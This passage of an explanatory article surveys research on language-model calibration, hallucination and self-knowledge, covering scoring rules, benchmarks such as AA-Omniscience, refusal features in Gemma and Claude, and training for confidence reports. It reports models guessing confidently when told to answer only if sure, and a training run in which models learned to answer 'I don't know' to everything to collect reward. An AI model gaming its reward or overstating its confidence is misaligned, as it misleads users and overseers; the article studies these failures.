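| Stated confidence | Asks the model to write down how sure it is | "95%" |
| Agreement | Asks the question ten times and counts the commonest answer | Jefferson, 8 of 10: 0.80 |
| Abstention | Allows "I don't know" as an answer | "Thomas Jefferson" |

Anyone can use the last three with an ordinary chatbot. Answer probabilities and P(True) need software that shows the model's word probabilities, and P(IK) needs extra training.

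Without lettered options, the model divides its probability among "Jefferson", "Thomas Jefferson" and every other phrasing of the same answer, so the probability of any one phrasing is not the chance that the answer is right.

To estimate P(True), the model judges a claim about the world, such as whether James Monroe was the third president, and it could judge a stranger's answer in the same way. P(IK) depends on the model itself, since different models know different facts, but a model might still estimate it by judging how hard the question is for anyone.

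Abstention gives the least detail, and it depends on more than the model's confidence. A model that declines a question when told to be cautious may guess without that instruction.

These methods can give very different figures for the same fact. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested small models, with up to 12 billion weights, on 7,731 facts such as where a particular person died. They calculated the probability each model assigned to a sentence when it contained each of the possible answers. With a single wording, most models were overconfident. Averaging the confidence over five wordings, and counting a wording as zero if a different answer was more probable, cut the calibration error of Qwen3.5-9B from 0.114 to 0.034. Part of the improvement is arithmetic, because an answer that is the most probable under three of five wordings can't score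 above 0.6, so the method lowers figures that were too high.

### What Kadavath and colleagues found

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied models with up to 52 billion weights, mostly before any training as assistants. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated. But when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse. Comparing the options is evidently easier for the models than deciding whether any of them is right.

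P(True) tests that second ability. Without examples in the prompt, the models' P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 worked examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and the answers the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall.

Showing the model five of its own answers before asking whether one of them was correct further improved its judgments on short questions. In one example, the five answers include Jefferson twice and Monroe once, and the model has to judge Monroe. The list gives the model evidence about its own uncertainty that it would otherwise lack.

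Answers written by smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge than answers written by larger ones. A weaker model's mistakes may be more obvious, while a model's own mistakes were plausible by its own estimate when it made them. The difference need not depend on authorship.

For P(IK), the researchers trained each model to predict its share of right answers on trivia questions, then tested the predictions on new trivia questions and on other tasks. They also trained a version on four tasks together. They did not train either version on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

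| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

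After training on trivia alone, the model was good at separating the trivia questions it usually got right from those it usually got wrong. It separated easy from hard arithmetic even better, but the percentages it gave for its chance of being right were badly off. It did worst when the task was to predict the last word of a passage, where it gave low percentages throughout. Its Brier score on that task was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%.

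So the network contained useful information about which questions it could answer, and some of what it learned from trivia carried over to other tasks. P(IK) also rose, as it should, when the researchers gave the model a relevant text along with the question. But they had to train the model to produce these figures, so the results don't show that a chatbot will express the same information when a user asks if it is sure.

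### How training as an assistant changes confidence

Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people rate highly. These models' answer probabilities were too extreme, and so badly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which evens out the probabilities, largely fixed this on three tests. If a question has two options at 95% and 5%, for example, this changes them to 76% and 24%. The more likely answer stays ahead, so on two-option questions the change can repair calibration but not discrimination.

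OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 also found that post-training had made calibration worse. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, list it among several studies suggesting this.

But training as an assistant can also make a model more willing to admit doubt. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) found that models trained to follow instructions were better than their predecessors at recognising unanswerable questions. Their test set, SelfAware, has 1,032 questions that three analysts agreed nobody can answer, such as "Are we alone in the universe?", and 2,337 that can be answered from Wikipedia. A program checks each reply for uncertainty by comparing it with a list of uncertain sentences.

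GPT-4 had an F1 score of 75% on a sample of 100 questions, and two volunteers averaged 85% on 100 questions. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 47%. With so few questions and only two people, the gap between GPT-4 and the volunteers could be due to chance.

SelfAware tests whether a model can recognise questions with no known answer, not whether it knows which facts it knows. People could recognise such questions without knowing much about themselves. GPT-4 answered only 43% of the answerable questions correctly. If it had known its limits, it would have declined many of the rest, and the test would have counted each refusal as a mistake.

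### Why a model might guess anyway

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered every time, giving 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Because the dates differed, at least two had to be wrong, so checking for agreement between runs would have been a good test of whether the model knew.

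Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues explain them in two steps. The first is about pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen someone's birthday can't work it out, but it has learned that a sentence about a birthday should contain a date. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate when classifying statements as valid or false.

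If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If many of the facts in a sample appear only once, many more are probably missing from it.

The second step explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 points from answering and nothing from declining, and guessing raises the expected score even when the chance of being right is 1%. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers choose between models and training methods partly by such scores, so they may choose the ones that guess.

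Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to tell the model the penalty. The tester picks a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score from answering is:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when c is greater than t. For a model that is 60% sure:

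| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. The version published in *Nature* in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives the correct figure of 3. It also describes an equivalent rule that may be easier to follow, in which a wrong answer earns 0 and declining earns t. With t = 0.75, a model that is 60% sure would earn an expected 0.6 points by answering and a certain 0.75 by declining.

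The rule rewards good self-knowledge but doesn't create it. When t = 0.75, a model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer but is right half the time will answer every question and average 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 per question.

### Objections to the scoring account

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject this account. They argue that a language model only continues patterns of text, so it cannot detect when it lacks a fact. They think rewarding "I don't know" would just teach it another phrase to produce in certain contexts.

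Whether a model says "I don't know" can depend on whether it has the fact, even though the phrase is generated text like any other. P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, and it would have been about 0.5 if the network held no information about which questions it could answer. The model may have learned only which topics are obscure, but declining questions on those topics would still prevent mistakes.

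Ackermann and Emanuilov also report an experiment in which an external program checked a model's claims against a store of facts and blocked those that failed. The program stopped every false answer. This is good evidence that looking facts up works, but it doesn't show that better incentives would fail.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. Yona and colleagues raise a more serious objection, which is that if a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, declining to answer when uncertain also withholds many right answers. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC, a measure of this separation, was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

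They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Reducing its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%.

If the 5% is a share of all questions, not just of the ones the model answers, the model would go from 75 right and 25 wrong out of 100 questions to 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 declined. About one in eight of its remaining answers would still be wrong.

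Yona and colleagues would rather have the model answer and say how sure it is. Suppose a model has 100 answers that it is 60% sure of, and 60 are right. If it should answer only when it is at least 75% sure, it should decline all 100, and the user loses 60 right answers. If it instead hedges each answer, as in "I think it was Jefferson, but I'm not certain", the user gets those 60 and knows to check. This only helps if the model hedges more when it is less sure, since the same warning on every answer doesn't help the user tell which are less reliable. The *Nature* paper acknowledges in its discussion that sorting replies into right, wrong and declined is too crude to deal with hedging.

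The mathematician Wei Xing raised a commercial objection on the news site ScienceAlert, arguing that users want confident answers and that estimating an answer's uncertainty takes more computing than guessing. If he is right, companies would still have reasons to prefer a model that guesses, so changing the tests might not change the products.

The scoring account also needs evidence of how much of today's guessing comes from tests that reward it. But rewards during training can affect how models answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), giving models moderate credit for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced their wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

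### Knowing more, declining more and telling right from wrong

A test that penalises wrong answers can reward three different improvements. Consider a model that would get 40 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all, on a test that subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

| Change to the model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 0 | −20 |
| It learns 20 more of the facts | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
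| It declines 50 questions at random | 20 | 30 | 50 | −10 |
| It declines 50 questions, mostly ones it would get wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 | 10 |

All three changes raise the score, but only the last requires the model to know which facts it knows. A tester can find out whether a model is declining at random by making it answer the questions it declined. The model in the third case would get 20 of the 50 right, the same rate as on the questions it chose to answer, while the model in the fourth would get only 10 right.

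*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the company Artificial Analysis, uses this kind of score. It has 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models are told that they should answer only if confident and that declining is better than a wrong answer. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At the test's release in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

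The paper also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get fully right. With the accuracy, this is enough to work out roughly what each model did:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | about 0 |
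| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | about −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate, but more of its answers were wrong than right. Its rate was low because it often declined to answer, and these figures don't show how well it chose which questions to decline. Similarly, Claude 4.1 Opus may have beaten GPT-5 because it was better at spotting its own mistakes, or because it knew more facts and was more cautious. We can't tell which, because nobody made it answer the questions it declined.

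A later result shows how much a model can raise its index just by knowing more. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right in April 2026, the highest accuracy on the test up to then, with a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. That rate covers only the 43% of questions it didn't get right, so it answered at most about 39% of all the questions wrongly, and its index must have been at least 18.

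That is far above GPT-5's score, although GPT-5.5 was even less likely to decline a question when it didn't know the answer. The improvement therefore came from knowing more facts. This fits Yona and colleagues' view that most progress on factual questions has come from adding knowledge. They also cite studies in which longer reasoning made models hallucinate more and decline less.

Their plot of 2025 results on SimpleQA Verified, another set of short factual questions, shows a similar pattern. Most leading models answered nearly everything and made many mistakes. The models with the highest accuracy on the questions they attempted declined many questions, and no model had high accuracy both on attempted questions and overall.

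The experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* separates declining from discrimination better, because it compares each model with itself. Four models answered 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, the original version of that test. The researchers then added a check. The model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined if they were not. The percentages below follow from the published scores:

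| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

With the check, GPT-5 declined an extra 37% of the questions. This removed 30 percentage points of wrong answers and only 7 of right ones. Dropping answers at random would have removed about 17 points of wrong answers and 20 of right ones. So the models' outputs contained good evidence about which answers were wrong, but the models didn't use it when they answered normally.

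The check, though, lowers all four models' scores on a test that counts only right answers. This is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues complain about. The experiment shows that such a test would discourage developers from adopting the check, but not that they would adopt it if the scoring changed. The check also requires two answers and a comparison for every question, which supports Xing's point about cost.

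The researchers also told the models the scoring rule. With a penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, even without the check. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but still not often enough, so all four had negative scores with penalties of 3 and 9.

A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence. With a penalty of 9, a negative score means that fewer than 90% were right. These models were therefore overconfident about facts even when told the exact penalty for a mistake.

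### Before and after answering, and in another language

Kale tested whether models judge their own correctness better once they have seen their answers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated how likely they were to answer each of 750 English trivia questions correctly, answered it, and then estimated again after being shown their own answer. This made little difference. GPT-5.4's AUROC rose from 0.567 to 0.606 and Claude's from 0.656 to 0.703, and both increases are within the margins of error. Claude was much better calibrated than GPT-5.4, but neither model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well.

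Kale also had two people sort 200 wrong answers to trivia, maths and logic questions by type of mistake. Answers with invented facts had the highest average confidence, 84% before answering and 76% afterwards. This may be partly because the group was defined as cases where the model "confidently generated fabricated facts", so answers that sounded hesitant were more likely to go into another group.

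To see whether confidence depends on language, Kale translated the questions into Marathi, which people speak mainly in the Indian state of Maharashtra. Native speakers also wrote 201 new questions about local events, using Marathi news reports. The table shows the calibration error (ECE) for factual questions:

| Questions | GPT-5.4, before answering | GPT-5.4, after | Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | Claude Sonnet 4.6, after |
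|---|---|---|---|---|
| English trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| The same trivia in Marathi | 0.205 | 0.189 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Local questions in Marathi | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.378 | 0.255 |

Translation hardly affected GPT-5.4 and made Claude somewhat worse. Both models did far worse on the local questions, but seeing their own answers helped them much more on these than on trivia.

Besides covering a different subject, the local questions are newer and fewer than the trivia questions, and people graded the answers to them and could give partial credit. Kale accepts that the gap may not be due to locality alone.

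The models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones fell much less clearly than their calibration. For confidence given before answering, GPT-5.4's AUROC was 0.521 on the local questions and 0.567 on English trivia, while Claude's was 0.558 and 0.656. With only 201 local questions, GPT-5.4's drop could easily be chance. A simple explanation for the poor calibration is that the models knew fewer of the local facts and did not lower their confidence enough to match. A model that gives 80% confidence on every question will look well calibrated on questions it gets right 80% of the time and badly overconfident on harder ones, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones in either set.

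## What a model's confidence is based on

If a model gives its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones, something inside it must differ between the two. That need not be information about whether the answer is true. When someone asks for the capital of France, the topic is familiar, the model says "Paris" every time, and Paris is right. Its confidence would be high whether it came from familiarity with the topic, from the consistency of its answers or from some further information about the truth. For a private person's birthday, all three would give low confidence. Only less ordinary questions separate them:

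| Question | Familiar topic | Same answer each time | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | yes | yes | yes |
| A private person's birthday | no | no | no |
| A famous singer's first school, when the model names a different one in each run | yes | no | no |
| Capital of Australia, when the model always says "Sydney" | yes | yes | no |

A model's confidence would be too high for Australia whether it was based on familiarity or consistency, but too high for the singer only if it was based on familiarity.

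### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of familiarity inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many simpler patterns, called features. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

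For all four kinds of name, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The main unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men". When the researchers turned this feature up, the smaller chat model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they removed it, refusals fell sharply. Turning up the known-name feature made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. So these features help cause refusals. The researchers had found them in the model before its chat training, which suggests that chat training connected refusal to an existing recognition mechanism.

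*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which Anthropic published on its Transformer Circuits Thread, describes how similar features work together in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. Any question from a user activates "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model recognises the name, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both.
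4. The model then answers.

When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could find no definite record of him. For Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". When Anthropic's researchers turned up the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. However, they needed changes much larger than the features' normal activity, and turning up the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The circuit therefore explains only part of this behavior.

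This mechanism helps explain one kind of confident error. When a user asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said that it couldn't name one with confidence. Several of the "known" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers turned them down far enough, the model refused. Recognising the name had been enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model did not know the answer. If this mechanism is common, confident errors should be especially likely for obscure facts about famous people.

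Anthropic's researchers say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects a deeper awareness of what the model knows or just a plausible guess based on the names in the question. A librarian who has never read an author can make a similar guess from how often people ask for the author's books.

The features also affect what a model reports less than whether it refuses. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma questions of the form "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and turning up the known-name feature increased that leaning only slightly.

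In an earlier Gemma chat model, they found another feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73 on questions the model had not refused. In ordinary text, it responds to phrases about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". Its activity could be a sign of doubt about the particular fact. But the questions covered both well-known and obscure names, so it may partly reflect how familiar the name is.

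### When confidence follows consistency

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested what models learn from being trained to predict their own accuracy. They used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, with four or ten options. As with P(IK), the models predicted their accuracy before answering.

They defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gave to the right option. Output consistency is how concentrated the model's probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

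consistency = 1 − H ÷ log M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each option. H is 0 if one option has all the probability and log M if the options share it equally.

Suppose a model puts 97% probability on a wrong option and 1% on each of the other three. The entropy is H = −0.97 × ln 0.97 − 3 × 0.01 × ln 0.01 ≈ 0.168. The maximum entropy for four options is ln 4 ≈ 1.386, so the consistency is 1 − 0.168 ÷ 1.386 ≈ 0.88, but the accuracy is only 0.01.

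| Right option | Wrong options | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 0.25 |

Yax and colleagues trained and tested the models on different topics. In medicine, for instance, the training questions covered surgery, pharmacology and many other fields, while the test questions covered ophthalmology, physiology and skin. The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after.

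These two figures are not directly comparable, because the untrained models wrote a percentage, while the trained ones gave a number through an extra output added to the network. The untrained models also received the request as raw text, without the usual chat formatting, which may have made their percentages worse. Training also left the network unable to answer questions. It became a separate predictor of how the original model would answer, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot could both answer and report its confidence this well.

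The more important result is what the trained confidence followed. For Qwen3.5-9B on the four-option tests, the correlations were:

| Test questions | With consistency | With accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.99 |

In medicine, the model was far too confident on many questions that it reliably got wrong. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, even when its true accuracy was close to zero. A predictor based on how consistently the model gives the same answer would make this mistake, because it would assign high confidence to any consistent answer, including a wrong one.

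In arithmetic, which looks like an exception, the test questions were much closer to the training questions than in the other tests. The models were tested on multiplying by a one-digit number, and their training set included harder multiplications as well as adding and subtracting one-digit numbers. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science or medicine questions, confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all the tests, the further a question was in meaning from the training questions, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

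The two patterns also appeared at different times. On science and medicine, the models' confidence first came to follow consistency. With more training, it matched their accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on new topics.

Yax and colleagues compare basing confidence on consistency to a first-person view, because the model uses a property of its own state. They compare basing confidence on learned accuracy in particular topics to a third-person view. Someone who had marked thousands of a model's sums could also learn which kinds it gets wrong, without seeing inside it.

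The extra output sat at the end of the network, next to the answer probabilities, so it might simply have copied them. To test this, Yax and colleagues retrained the models with the extra output halfway through the network. The overall correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, and the main loss was the close match with accuracy in arithmetic. On science and medicine, confidence still followed consistency more closely than accuracy, by about the same margin as before, so the models were not just copying the final probabilities.

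The correlations of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy leave open whether the medical predictions contained anything beyond consistency. If confidence were just consistency plus unrelated noise, its correlation with accuracy would be 0.94 times the correlation between consistency and accuracy. The correlation between consistency and accuracy would then have to be about 0.86 to produce 0.81. If it was lower, the predictions contained some extra information about which answers were right. Comparing questions with equal consistency would test this more directly.

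Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect its confident errors from its own internal signals. Its training text contains falsehoods, so it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and both may produce the same signal. They also cite a vision experiment in which people's confidence followed their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy, though the experiment measured consistency by how likely people were to give the same answer again.

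But a firm false belief can still conflict with a model's other beliefs. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia may also state correctly that the country's parliament meets in Canberra. Comparing the two answers might reveal the mistake. In Yax and colleagues' experiments, the models had to give their prediction without any written reasoning, so they had little chance to make such comparisons.

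### When confidence follows commitment

The confidence percentage that a chatbot writes may depend more on whether it would commit to its answer than on whether the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and state their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran had not mentioned this choice when asking for the confidence.

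In four models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. For confidence stated as a number, the AUROC was typically 0.20 higher for the choice than for correctness. For the probabilities the models gave to the answer options, the difference was typically only 0.02. These probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated numbers did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. Kumaran found the same pattern in the stated confidence of four reasoning models.

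The difference in AUROC could arise from a simple cutoff. If a model withholds every answer it is less than 60% sure of, its confidence will predict its choices perfectly, however badly it predicts whether the answers are right. Kumaran therefore also removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but it barely predicted whether the answer was right. So these models' stated confidence added almost no information about correctness beyond what their answer probabilities already contained.

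A chatbot's "95% sure" may therefore mainly mean that it will stick to its answer. Kumaran also changed the internal activity associated with stated confidence in Gemma 4, and this changed how often the model withheld its answers. So the model's stated confidence and its later decision whether to withhold an answer seem to depend partly on the same internal state.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

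Developers can also train a model to report its confidence better while keeping its ability to answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The usual reward, like the score on most tests, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it encourages guessing. They subtracted a Brier score from it:

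reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is:

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by stating q = p, which gives it an expected score of p². Since p² rises with p, it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model's expected score is 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0%, it scores 0.

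Some other scoring rules would encourage a model to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score, a model with a 50% chance of being right would score an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 for an honest attempt, but 0 for the deliberate mistake.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B either on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, or on mathematics. They then tested it on the same kind of questions and on other question sets:

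| Trained on | Reward | AUROC, same kind | AUROC, new kinds | ECE, same kind | ECE, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right answers only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | With Brier score | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Right answers only | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | With Brier score | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The new reward lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points in any of these comparisons. After training on HotpotQA, the model separated right answers from wrong ones about as well on new kinds of question as on familiar ones, but its calibration was much worse on the new ones. It had apparently learned something general about which answers were doubtful, but not how far to lower its confidence on an unfamiliar test. It also gave high confidence to contradictory answers in different runs. On new kinds of question,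 its confidences in different answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%, even though only one could be right.

Part of the skill on HotpotQA may have been ordinary reading. For two-thirds of the questions, the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer, and any careful reader could notice that the evidence was missing. Noticing missing evidence can't explain the improvement on new question sets that came without paragraphs, such as trivia.

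Park and colleagues trained models to say whether they knew an answer, using a method that resembles evolution. They made many slightly altered copies of a model, scored each one, and adjusted the original to be more like the copies that scored best. A copy earned one point for a right answer and another for a correct "yes" or "no" about whether it knew the answer. When copies earned points only for the second, the model learned to reply "I don't know" to every question and then report, correctly, that it didn't know.

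They scored the result with the measure they had used on the commercial models, called d′:

d′ = z(share of right answers with "yes") − z(share of wrong answers with "yes")

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that says "yes" for 84% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones has a d′ of about 1. Park and colleagues trained only on TriviaQA, a set of English trivia questions, but d′ also rose on three other sets:

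| Qwen2.5 model | TriviaQA | FreebaseQA | NQ Open | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.20 → 0.93 | 0.30 → 1.12 | 0.19 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.66 |
| 3B | 0.29 → 1.02 | 0.27 → 1.17 | 0.34 → 0.84 | 0.19 → 0.60 |
| 7B | 0.64 → 0.94 | 0.73 → 0.99 | 0.53 → 0.68 | 0.50 → 0.65 |

The gains were smaller in other languages. In Chinese, the smallest model's d′ rose from 0.08 to 0.29, but it got only 6% of the questions right, and its "yes" or "no" was correct for only 8%. It must have said "yes" to more than 90% of the questions it got wrong. So a model can get slightly better at separating what it knows from what it doesn't while still claiming to know almost everything.

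Training for calibration alone improved discrimination only slightly. When Park and colleagues applied an existing calibration method to the 3B model, its ECE fell from 0.73 to 0.02, but its AUROC rose only from 0.60 to 0.64. Their own method raised the AUROC to 0.75. Another existing method, which trains models to decline questions beyond their knowledge, greatly improved a 1.5B model's score on that task but reduced its d′ from 0.44 to −0.24.

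Park and colleagues also tried to rule out familiarity as the explanation. They taught the 1.5B model half of a set of facts about fictional events, then trained it on TriviaQA with their method. Its d′ on the fictional facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They conclude that the model was using its internal state, since no fictional name could have been familiar beforehand.

The evidence for this is weak. The facts the model had studied were familiar by the time of the test, so it could still have relied on familiarity. The published percentages also imply that it hardly ever said "yes". It got 48.91% of the answers wrong, so its reports would have been correct for 48.91% of the questions if it had always said "no". They were actually correct for 48.97%. With a d′ of 0.65, this means it said "yes" to roughly one question in a thousand, so the result depends on a handful of answers.

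The gains on real trivia are much better supported, but they could come from the model learning to recognize questions on which it has no settled answer. A model is likely to get such questions wrong in any question set, so learning to say "no" to them would improve its results on every set. This could also explain Damani and colleagues' results. Neither study checked whether the training helped with errors that the model makes every time.

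### Testing for consistent errors

To test whether a model can detect errors it makes consistently, a tester has to compare right and wrong answers that are equally consistent. For example, the tester could keep only the questions that the model answers the same way in all ten of ten runs, and calculate the AUROC of its confidence on those. If confidence depended only on consistency, this AUROC would be close to 0.5, even if the AUROC on the full set was high. With 150 right answers and 50 wrong ones, the standard error would be about 0.05, so an AUROC of 0.65 would be good evidence that confidence also depends on other information.

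Getting the same answer in ten runs is only a rough check of how settled that answer is. A model that gives an answer 93% of the time will give it in all ten runs about half the time, so some answers that pass the check would still be less settled than others. If the answer probabilities are available, the tester should use them to match right answers with wrong ones.

Such a test can work because a model doesn't always use all of its information when it answers, so it can give a wrong answer despite having information that the answer is wrong. The small Gemma model that completed a sentence by calling olives a fruit also answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit. If it gave both responses every time, asking the second question would reveal a conflict that repeating the first never would.

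The test questions would also have to be very different from those the model had trained on, since Yax and colleagues' models learned how accurate they were on particular kinds of question. The right and wrong answers should concern equally familiar names. Otherwise, a high AUROC could come from the mechanism that lets Claude answer questions about Michael Jordan but decline those about Michael Batkin.

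## Whether models can predict which tasks they will complete

Even a model that knows all the relevant facts can make mistakes during a task. If a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time and can't correct mistakes, it will complete the task about 54% of the time. To predict whether it will succeed, the model has to judge how long the task is, where it might make mistakes, and whether it would notice them.

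What a model is predicting also depends on when someone asks. Before the work starts, every attempt at a task looks the same to the model, so it can't tell which ones will fail. It can at best state its success rate over many attempts. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) calls accuracy in estimating this rate capability calibration. A model that fixes a bug in seven of ten attempts should say 70%, and one failure doesn't make that estimate wrong. During the work, the model can also use signs of how the current attempt is going. Afterwards, it is judging a finished product, which someone who knows nothing about the model could also judge.

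### Predictions before starting

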